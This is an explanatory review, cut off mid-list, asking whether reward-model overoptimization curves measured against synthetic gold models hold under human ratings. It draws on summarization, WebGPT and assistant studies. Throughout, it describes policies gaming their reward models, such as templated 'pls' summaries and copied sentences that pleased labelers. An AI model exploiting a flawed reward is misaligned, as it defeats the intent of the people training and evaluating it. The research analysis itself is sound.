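# Do reward-model overoptimization results from synthetic gold models hold under real human judgment?

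## How a gold model replaces human raters, and what the replacement assumes

Reward model overoptimization can occur when developers train a language model on human preferences. People cannot judge every answer the model writes during training, so developers collect a limited set of human judgments, train a second network (the reward model) to predict them, and then train the language model to earn high predicted scores. The answers improve at first, but past a certain point the predicted score keeps rising while the answers stall or get worse, because training has begun to reward the reward model's mistakes. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, from a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as this kind of training is called, describes a recurring pattern in which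 the training reward looks healthy throughout a run while downstream evaluations peak and then decline.

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which fitted short formulas to the rise and fall of quality as optimization increases. A larger "gold" reward model took the place of human raters because human labels are expensive. A curve of quality against optimization needs many points, and the differences between neighbouring points are small, so each point needs a large number of labels. Later accounts often leave out the replacement. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the finding as a growing gap between the proxy and the "true reward", although that reward was the output of another network. Whether the formulas hold for human judgment depends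 on what exactly the gold model replaced, which is easiest to see in a training run that used people throughout.

### Training on human preferences

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers started from a model they had fine-tuned on the posters' own summaries. Labelers then read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one. The researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons.

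To build the reward model, the researchers took the fine-tuned language model and added an output that gives a single number, r, for a post and a summary. They trained it so that the difference between two scores yields the probability of the human choice:

P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a reward of 0.8 can't be interpreted without knowing what has a reward of 0.

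The policy is the language model being optimized. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round of training, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. The researchers also subtracted a penalty from the reward, λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability of summary y under the current policy and π₀(y) is its probability under the starting model. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from the starting model. This keeps the outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable.

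Human raters also compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. A policy's win rate is the share of these comparisons it won. A policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61%, while a model ten times its size that had learned only from written examples won 43%.

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This takes more compute for each answer, but the method can compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of the method, mentions that best-of-64 beat the reinforcement learning version of WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web.

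Researchers usually compare how much optimization PPO and best-of-n have applied by measuring the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point. This is the log ratio in the penalty above, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs and measured in nats. The same post gives a special case in which the new policy draws from the old one until a response lands in some chosen subset. The KL divergence is then minus the log of the subset's probability under the old policy. If the subset holds the best responses, one nat means the new policy draws only from the best 37%, and ten nats means it draws only from the best one in about 22,000.

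For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With n = 16 this gives 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats, and with n = 1024 it gives 6.93 − 1.00 = 5.93 nats. Using 64 times as many samples adds about four nats, so best-of-n is a poor tool for extreme optimization.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula gives an upper bound on the true KL divergence, not its exact value. Their counterexample is a model with two equally probable outputs, one better than the other. However large n becomes, the KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is a safe assumption for a paragraph of free text but not for a one-word answer. They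 also showed that a best-of-n policy can win at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons against the policy it draws from, or 94% for n = 16.

### The gold-model experiment, step by step

Gao and colleagues worked in the setting of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project in which labelers compared responses to a broad range of written instructions. That project had produced a 6-billion-parameter reward model trained on human comparisons. Gao and colleagues froze this model and treated its scores as the ground truth.

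The researchers then had a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher gold score always went into the dataset as the preferred one, however small the difference. This gave 100,000 synthetic comparisons. The researchers held back a tenth for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the remaining 90,000. They dropped two smaller models that barely beat chance. They optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, sometimes with PPO and sometimes with best-of-n, and the gold model scored the responses at each stage. This produced a pair of curves against KL divergence, one showing the proxy's scores for the policy and the other showing the gold model's.

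The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They plotted the curves against d, the square root of the KL divergence, a choice with some theoretical support. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proved that if response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy that has moved K nats can gain more than σ√(2K). In that model, perfect optimization is a straight line in d, and a curve's departure from the line shows how much gain is lost to an imperfect proxy.

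For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α and β are numbers fitted to the data. The slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/2β. Putting that back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score. It is the place where the maximum occurs.) The curve returns to zero, so that all the gain has vanished, at d = α/β.

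With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a height of 1.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward for α = 1, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 2.44 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these numbers, increasing the number of samples from 16 to 147 gains a tenth of a standard deviation, and increasing it to 1,024 loses half of that gain. The loss becomes large only at sample sizes that nobody would use in a product.

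For reinforcement learning the fitted form is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The slope here is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = e ≈ 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. If β is 0.4, the peak moves to d = 4.48, or 20 nats. Reducing β by a fifth therefore nearly triples the amount of optimization the policy can take before gold reward declines. Even if the curve had the right shape for human judgment, small errors in the coefficients would put the stopping point in quite the wrong place.

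The evidence for the best-of-n formula is strong within this setting. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its prediction held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near the start because its slope is infinite at d = 0, and they say it probably fails there. They kept it because the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed another free parameter. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended this formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. It fitted well there too, but a plain quadratic in d had a similar error. The hump shape of the curves probably deserves more confidence than the exact formulas.

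### The claims

Besides the two formulas, Gao and colleagues drew other conclusions from the curves, five of which bear on how developers train real systems.

1. As optimization continues, gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy's score keeps rising.
2. The coefficients change smoothly with the size of the proxy, along roughly logarithmic trends. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changes at all and β shrinks as the proxy grows, so one can predict the peak for a reward model that nobody has yet trained. The dependence on the amount of data is less tidy. More comparisons help, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies learned almost nothing.
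3. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look alike at equal proxy score. Reinforcement learning spends far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so KL is a bad yardstick for comparing the two methods.
4. A KL penalty, of the kind that Stiennon and colleagues used, acts like early stopping. It limits how far the policy travels along the curve and does not lift the curve.
5. Policy size matters little. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was nearly the same.

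These findings are not equally well supported. The claim about policy size rests on two sizes. On the AI Alignment Forum, where Gao announced the paper under the name leogao, the team said in a reply that the KL penalty result had proved sensitive to hyperparameters and that they were less confident in it than in the others. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are only approximately alike, since reinforcement learning begins with a wider gap between proxy and gold and ends with a higher gold peak. The researchers used KL as the axis mostly because earlier work had, as one of them explained in the LessWrong thread on *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*.

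Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to optimization pushing responses outside the range on which the proxy was trained. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They look beyond noise because noise alone would not make gold reward fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for quality and partly for luck, in proportion to their variances. When the variances are equal, half of every proxy gain is real, so noise slows the improvement but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues read α as reflecting the loss to noise and β as reflecting the failure outside the training range. A reader in the LessWrong thread objected that such effects need not separate so neatly, and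 the reply was that only some of the noise effect separates cleanly and the rest is "a bit blurry".

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to predict the effect of retraining. Developers often collect new human comparisons partway through training and fit a new reward model. If each of k rounds covers a distance of d/k, and the coefficients stay the same from round to round, the total gain is d(α − β log d + β log k), which is βd log k more than a single round would give. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

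The basic pattern has held up in newer versions of the experiment. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found it with rewards from rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. On a medical task, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable gold reward grows very slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They leave a test with human preferences to future work. A larger gold model shows that the result does not depend on the particular network OpenAI used in 2022, but it does not show whether the result holds for human raters.

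### What Gao and colleagues conceded, and what changes when people return

The paper warns that the synthetic results might not transfer to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. In the version published under the same title at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) go further and say that the synthetic method can only give a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. This complicates the second claim above, because part of the smooth improvement with proxy size could be real robustness, and part could be larger proxies getting better at copying one particular network.

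The other warning, which the researchers call the main limitation, is that labels can differ from what people intend. For example, a labeler may choose a response that only appears to do what was asked. The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the source of its labels, but it cannot measure any gap between the labels and the intention behind them. On the Alignment Forum, Gao suggested that this second gap plausibly contains most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective for an AI system.

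One prompt in the paper's sample of outputs is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picked "A sponge", the standard answer, which the gold model scored 0.48. At n = 30,000 it picked a response about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge, but the experiment recorded the pothole response as an improvement. One prompt proves nothing about averages, and the researchers caution that single questions do not follow the clean trend.

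The gold-model design replaces four parts of the summarization project, most obviously the source of the labels. Stiennon and colleagues hired many people to compare summaries, trained them, answered their questions and checked their work. In the synthetic design, a single fixed function, the gold model, supplies every label. Human opinion enters only indirectly, through the comparisons used to train the gold model, so anything the model failed to learn from those people is missing from the rest of the experiment.

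Replacing human raters with a gold model also removes label noise. The gold model's labels are always consistent, even on close pairs, whereas Stiennon's labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Gao and colleagues tried drawing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but stopped because the results were noisier. When Aouad and colleagues drew labels that way, 33.6% of them changed.

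The design also assumes that the proxy and the gold model never make the same mistake, because it counts the proxy as wrong only where the two disagree. But the gold model and the proxies in the original experiment were all GPT-3 models with an extra output for the score, and the proxies learned from the gold model's judgments. If both overrate a confident tone, for example, a policy that learns to sound confident will score higher on both, and only a human reader could detect that the gain is false.

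The last substitution is in who judges the finished policy. In the summarization work, people judged it, and they could notice a fault that no reward model had picked up, or miss one. In the synthetic design, the gold model that wrote the labels also judges the policy. The gold model is itself a network trained on human comparisons of ordinary responses, and heavy optimization moves the policy away from ordinary responses. Gold reward therefore falls where the policy's responses are least like the ones people judged to train the gold model. The gold model could be too harsh or too generous there, and no measurement inside the experiment can settle which.

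## Human ratings of heavily optimized summaries

The most direct human test of overoptimization predates the gold-model curves. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had people judge summaries to find out how far they could optimize a policy against their reward model before its scores became useless.

### Policies trained under weaker and weaker penalties

The researchers trained several policies with PPO against one reward model, lowering the KL penalty coefficient to let some policies move further from the starting policy than others. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries, and the researchers compared the resulting win rates with those predicted from the reward model's scores.

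Under light optimization, the labelers preferred the new summaries more often. With further optimization, the human win rate fell behind the reward model's prediction and then declined, until labelers liked the policies with higher reward-model scores less. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall with a gold model. In the human data too, random labeling errors could have flattened the curve but could not have made it decline.

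Stiennon and colleagues published the win rates only as a plot. The plot is enough to show that win rates rise and then fall, but not to determine whether the gold-model formulas fit. An appendix lists how far several of the PPO policies had moved from their starting models. The comparison counts below are sums of the batches in that appendix, and d is the square root of the KL divergence.

| Reward model | Human comparisons used to train it | KL coefficient | KL (nats) | d |
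|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1.3B | about 10,800 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Third, 1.3B | about 47,100 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Third, 1.3B | about 47,100 | 0.07 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Third, 1.3B | about 47,100 | 0.05 | 19.0 | 4.4 |
| Final, 1.3B | about 64,700 | 0.05 | 18.0 | 4.2 |
| Final, 6.7B | about 64,700 | 0.05 | 14.0 | 3.7 |

The human-rated sweep used the third reward model. Halving the coefficient from 0.10 to 0.05 moved the policy five times as far from its starting point, so a small change in a hand-chosen setting can cover a large part of the curve.

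The sweep also went far beyond the values in the table, to a policy 250 nats from its starting model. The summaries had fewer than 48 tokens, so that is more than 5 nats per token. On a typical token, that policy assigned more than 180 times the probability that the starting model did. The final 1.3B policy, which won 61% of its comparisons with the references, had moved less than one nat per token. Any developer would notice the collapse at 250 nats, but decisions about when to stop training depend on the range from a few nats to a few dozen, where there is much less human evidence.

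### What the policy wrote at 250 nats

Stiennon and colleagues printed eight summaries from the 250-nat policy beside the human references. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summaries follow much the same template whatever the complaint in the post. All eight contain a triple question mark, the misspelled phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea that includes "pls". Six have someone acting "stubbornly", and six mention an attempted compromise, although none of the references does. The researchers describe the summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still convey the rough gist of each post.

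Another test in the paper suggests where the plea came from. The researchers took posts from r/tifu, a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end of each reference summary. The final 1.3B reward model scored the summary higher with the added question about two-thirds of the time, and the 6.7B model did so about a quarter of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, and people who write about those usually want advice, so a small reward model could easily learn that a good summary includes a request for help. This explanation is an inference, because the test used a later reward model than the one used to optimize the 250-nat policy. The difference between the two models fits Gao and colleagues' claim that larger proxies are harder to exploit.

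No rater needs training to mark these summaries down, which can't be taken for granted of a gold model.

### Best-of-n, ROUGE and reinforcement learning

The researchers ran a second human-rated test with best-of-n, in which the 1.3B supervised model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post. The best-of-n formula gives 6.6 nats for 2,048 summaries, so the test covers only mild optimization. The researchers selected summaries using three reward models: the final 1.3B and 6.7B models, and an earlier 1.3B model trained on about three-quarters as much data. They also selected summaries using ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference.

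Summary quality peaked sooner under optimization against ROUGE than against any of the reward models, and at a much lower win rate. It also appeared to fall much faster after the peak. Overoptimization under human judgment therefore occurs with proxies other than learned reward models, and it began sooner with the weaker proxy, as the gold-model work would predict. The milder overoptimization of the reward models is also consistent with that work, since the best-of-n formula predicts small losses at any practical number of samples.

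In an appendix, the researchers also compare best-of-n and PPO policies, though they don't plot the results. At equal average reward, labelers judged the two to be similar in quality, but the PPO policies had moved further in KL divergence. Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a gold model, though the match is loose. The researchers published no win rates for this comparison, so "similar" could hide a difference of several points, and the gold-model curves did differ in detail, with reinforcement learning reaching a higher peak.

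The part about KL divergence needs no raters at all. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) derives the policy with the highest possible win rate against the starting model at each level of KL divergence, when the reward decides every comparison. Its win rate is

((c − 1)e^c + 1) / (c(e^c − 1))

where c sets the strength of the optimization. At c = 9 the KL divergence is 1.2 nats and the win rate is 88.9%. Best-of-8 also costs 1.2 nats, and it wins 8/9 of comparisons, which is again 88.9%. Best-of-n is so close to the optimum that PPO has almost no room to do better and plenty of room to do worse, for example by changing features of the text that have no effect on the reward. The true gap may be wider than Stiennon and colleagues measured, because they used the analytic formula for best-of-n, which Beirami and colleagues showed to be an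 upper bound.

Stiennon and colleagues also checked whether the reward models still predicted human choices on optimized text. They took pairs of summaries written by a single policy and measured how often each metric gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred.

| Policy that wrote both summaries | Another labeler | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
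| 1.3B supervised | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% | 57.7% |
| 6.7B supervised | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% | 56.9% |
| 6.7B trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% |

On summaries from the optimized policy, the 6.7B reward model's agreement with labelers dropped by seven or eight points. Labelers' agreement with one another dropped by about as much, though that figure has a standard error of 5.9 points. Much of the reward model's drop therefore probably reflects how similar the summaries had become, rather than overoptimization. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell to about chance. At 14 nats, the 6.7B reward model still predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did, and it was well short of being anti-correlated with labelers' choices.

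### The labelers, and the project that came before

These results depend on who did the judging. Stiennon and colleagues hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. After paid training, the researchers kept recruits who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better on a nine-point scale. The researchers drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to track agreement, and they fired the lowest performers.

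The headline figures, 77% agreement between labelers and researchers and 73% among researchers, come from pairs written by the 1.3B supervised model, before any optimization. On the evaluations behind the main win rates, labelers agreed 73% of the time, both with researchers and with each other. Agreement among researchers fell to about 65% when both summaries came from one reinforcement-learning policy sampled at high temperature. People are less consistent when they compare two outputs of the same optimized policy than when they compare a policy with a fixed reference, but a human-rated curve needs only the second kind of comparison.

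The researchers made this effort because of an earlier OpenAI project, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). That team fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 judgments in which labelers at Scale chose the best of four summaries. The labelers preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

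The policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news. A rule that copied the first three sentences, with no learning, beat it by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news. The instructions had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying policy was accurate in 26 and 29 of them, against 8 and 19 for the supervised model. The labelers were therefore rewarding a real gain in accuracy, but accuracy did not explain why they so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. The researchers concluded that the labelers' standard of quality differed from their own, and they suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was quick.

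Agreement rates point the same way. With four options, chance agreement is 25%. Two of the researchers picked the same Reddit summary 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeler did so only 38% of the time. (The main text puts the second figure at 46%, which the paper's own table gives as the rate between two labelers.)

A human-rated curve drawn with these labelers would have shown quality climbing to 96%, with no sign that the developers should stop, because the policy had fitted the habits of the same people who then judged it. Ziegler and colleagues warned that evaluating a model with "the same set of humans" who trained it is "perilous", because it shows only that training fitted the labels. A gold-model experiment has the same weakness in a purer form, since one network both provides the training labels and judges the policy. Using human judges instead removes the gold network's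 errors but leaves the labelers' own.

The 2019 project also included a small gold-model experiment and compared it with the human version. For a task of continuing a story in a positive mood, the researchers trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews and used it to simulate a labeler who always chose the more positive text. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these simulated choices, a policy scored nearly as well on the classifier as it could by training on the classifier directly. The researchers then trained a policy on 5,000 real human comparisons, and labelers preferred its continuations to those of the classifier-trained policy in 77% of cases. A review classifier is a much cruder substitute for human judgment than a 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the labelers may have favoured a policy trained on their own choices. Still, good performance in the simulation did not mean that people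 would like the result.

Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining the reward model would extend the useful range, but they did not test this. In a related comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model that kept receiving fresh human labels and another with a reward model that learned only from the original model's outputs. Both used 60,000 labels. Labelers preferred the policy with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. Both figures are uncertain because human evaluations in this project were noisy from run to run. On Reddit, for example, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

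### How far the 2020 curve can be trusted

Stiennon and colleagues drew their curve using an early reward model that they later replaced. Of the roughly 47,100 comparisons used to train it, about 9,000 included a summary from an optimized policy, and none of those policies had moved more than 3.2 nats from its starting model. The sweep ran to 250 nats, so nearly all of it was outside the range covered by the training data. The final reward models were trained on about 17,600 further comparisons, almost half of which were between two summaries from the same policy, which had moved either 9.4 or 19 nats. A reward model trained on those comparisons would probably have held up for longer, but the paper contains no PPO sweep against it. The earlier curve shows that a decline happens, but it is a poor guide to where the decline would begin for a better reward model.

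A second difficulty is that the points come from separate training runs with different KL penalties, whereas the gold-model method can score a single run as it trains. The two kinds of curve are comparable if a KL penalty works like early stopping, but Gao's team was less confident in that claim than in its others.

The human sweep also used only one reward model, so it cannot test whether the peak shifts smoothly as the reward model grows, which is the most useful part of the scaling laws for anyone planning a training run. The nearest human evidence is about accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and found that doubling the size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy in predicting human choices, while doubling the data added about 1.1. This shows that accuracy improves regularly with size, but not how much further a policy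 can safely be optimized against a larger reward model.

Finally, the task is narrow. Summaries of fewer than 48 tokens leave a policy little room to pad or mislead at length, and a rater can check one against the post in a few minutes. The labelers who judged the policies also came from the pool that supplied the training data. Close supervision made them better judges than the 2019 group, though their preference for detail still affected the scores. The optimized policies wrote longer summaries, and correcting for length lowered their win rates by about five points.

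### Later reproductions, and who judged them

The Reddit dataset became a standard test for this kind of training, but later studies mostly stopped using human evaluators. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole pipeline with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and ran every stage with four random seeds. They trained their reward models on the original human comparisons, but used GPT-3.5 to judge the finished policies against the reference summaries. By that measure, they reproduced the gains from training on human feedback. Win rates rose with model size, and the two larger models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3B policy. Because the main comparison was between model sizes, the study provides little evidence about what happens when optimization goes too far.

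Huang and colleagues also describe the released dataset in detail, and their description suggests that part of the human curve could be recovered with little work. Each comparison records the policies that wrote the two summaries and the labeler's choice. The appendix to the 2020 paper lists 981 comparisons between reference summaries and the 3.8-nat policy, 215 for the 9.4-nat policy and 208 for the 19-nat policy, so anyone could compute these three win rates. The estimates would be rough, since with 208 comparisons the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points.

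Later sweeps over optimization strength have used models as judges. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to judge its Reddit summaries. Its plots of reward against KL divergence come from a different task, writing positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the ground truth, much like the simulated labeler of 2019. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tried six KL coefficients from 0 to 0.2 on two of its models, similar in form to the 2020 sweep, and used a gold reward model to determine win rates against the reference responses.

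*Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) studied reward models trained in one language and applied in another. It evaluated aligned models using both human raters and model judges whose verdicts correlated with human ones, and it plotted win rates against KL divergence. The plot showed no clear correlation, and the paper reported no overoptimization. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary training settings. But the plot compared different models rather than one policy at increasing optimization strengths, so it could hide a rise and fall in each model's own win rate. None of these later studies had people rate a single Reddit policy at successive strengths, though someone may have done so since 2024.

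Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took another route to a human curve. They started with texts that several people had already rated, including summaries, machine translations and short stories, and simulated optimization by giving more weight to the texts with high proxy scores. The average human rating of the reweighted collection shows how much quality the proxy would buy. If d again stands for the square root of the KL divergence, they proved that for small d the human gain is approximately

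Ad + Bd²

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, with A replacing α and B replacing −β. Gao and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted the data, but here the form can be derived mathematically for almost any proxy and any measure of quality. A equals √2 times the covariance between human rating and proxy score, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate with the proxy at 0.5, A is 0.71. With a perfect proxy, A rises to √2, and the first term alone gives the upper bound that Aouad and colleagues derived for normally distributed quality.

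In tests on held-out texts, the two-term formula predicted human gains better than A alone, which is evidence from real ratings that the gold-model formula has the right form near its starting point. However, the tests went only up to 0.10 nats, and best-of-2 already reaches 0.19. Choi and colleagues say that a negative B means the gain is levelling off and should not be taken to predict a later fall. Their method reweights texts that people have already rated, so people never judge an optimized policy's output. When they trained policies as a check, a frozen reward model scored the results, and the gain was about half of what the reweighting had predicted.

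## Human ratings of optimized assistants and question-answering systems

Most systems that developers train on human preferences are assistants and question-answering models. Their answers are longer than Reddit summaries and can be about anything, so the rise and fall seen in the summaries might not carry over. Three projects from 2021 and 2022 had people rate such systems at more than one strength of optimization. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained a general chat assistant at Anthropic. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, the project that supplied Gao and colleagues with their gold model.

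Only the InstructGPT ratings rise and then fall.

| Source | Method | Strengths that people rated | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakano and colleagues | Best-of-n | n up to 64 (3.2 nats) | 68% over the starting policy at n = 64, no decline reported |
| Nakano and colleagues | PPO | About 12 nats | 58% over the starting policy |
| Bai and colleagues | Best-of-n | n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 | Rose with n |
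| Bai and colleagues | PPO | Snapshots during training, mostly under 100 nats | Rose, but by less than the reward model predicted |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO | KL coefficients from 0 to 2 | Poor at 0 and at 2, best around 0.01 to 0.02 |

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning in WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues took most of their questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser, and this imitation policy is the starting point in the table. Contractors then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers. They judged whether an answer's references supported its claims, and did not have to research the question themselves. The researchers trained the reward models on around 16,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

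Best-of-64 won 68% of its comparisons. If every rater had agreed with the reward model on every pair, it would have won 64/65, or 98%, which is the limit Beirami and colleagues proved. The gap reflects both the raters' inconsistency and the reward model's mistakes, and the win rate alone cannot separate them. The lack of a decline doesn't count against the gold-model results, because a best-of-n curve may peak well beyond 64 samples, as it did at n = 147 in the earlier worked example.

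Human evaluations were noisy and expensive, so the researchers also trained a second reward model on a separate part of the comparisons and used it to score the answers the first model picked. To avoid drawing new answers for every value of n, they drew N answers to a question once, ranked them by the first model's score, and calculated how often each would score highest among n drawn at random from the N. With N = 4 and n = 2, the top answer scores highest in three of the six possible pairs, the second in two, and the third in one. The second model's scores, weighted by these shares, give the expected quality at that n. Gao and colleagues later used the same estimator with gold scores, and it would work equally well with human ratings of the N answers.

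The second model predicted human preference well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expected it to overestimate preference at much larger n, because enough optimization would eventually exploit its mistakes too. They endorsed it only for policies trained without reinforcement learning.

Nakano and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policy moved nearly four times as far from the starting point as best-of-64 did, and raters liked it less. This fits Gao's finding that reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence for the same improvement, but it fits less well with the finding that reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. Nakano and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the reward model's training data came mainly from imitation and best-of-n policies, which may have made the reward model harder for best-of-n to exploit. Best-of-n also lets the model visit many more websites before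 it commits to an answer. Combining best-of-n with reinforcement learning gave little benefit over best-of-n alone, possibly because both methods exploit the same reward model.

### Why a single rating cannot show a peak

The 58% figure describes one policy at one distance from its starting point, which is how most papers report human evaluations. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), for example, reports large gains for GopherCite, another question-answering system, both from reranking its answers with a reward model and from using that model as a target for reinforcement learning. A gain over the starting policy doesn't show which side of the curve's peak the policy is on.

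A single rating can't show whether a policy has passed the peak in gold reward. Gao's best-of-n formula gives gold reward as d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward is 0.75 at both d = 1 and d = 3. A policy with that score could be 1 nat from its starting point, with more improvement available, or 9 nats away and well past the peak reward of 1. Knowing the distance helps, but one rating still gives only one equation with two unknowns, α and β. Ratings at two distances are enough to solve for both if the formula is right, and testing the formula takes a third. Without a formula, researchers need ratings on both sides of the peak.

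Developers also try to stop before quality falls. Nakano and colleagues used human evaluations to compare a couple of KL limits for their largest model, then used the results to choose limits for the smaller models. A policy chosen this way is likely to be near the best point the researchers tried, so its rating is almost no evidence of how quickly quality falls beyond that point.

### A second reward model as the judge

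Bai and colleagues regard human ratings of successive snapshots as the rigorous test of overoptimization, but they also wanted a cheaper one. Their main dataset held about 140,000 comparisons by crowdworkers, who chatted with an assistant and chose the better of two responses at each turn. (When trying to provoke harmful behaviour, they chose the worse response.) The test has five steps:

1. Split the comparisons in half.
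2. Train one reward model on each half.
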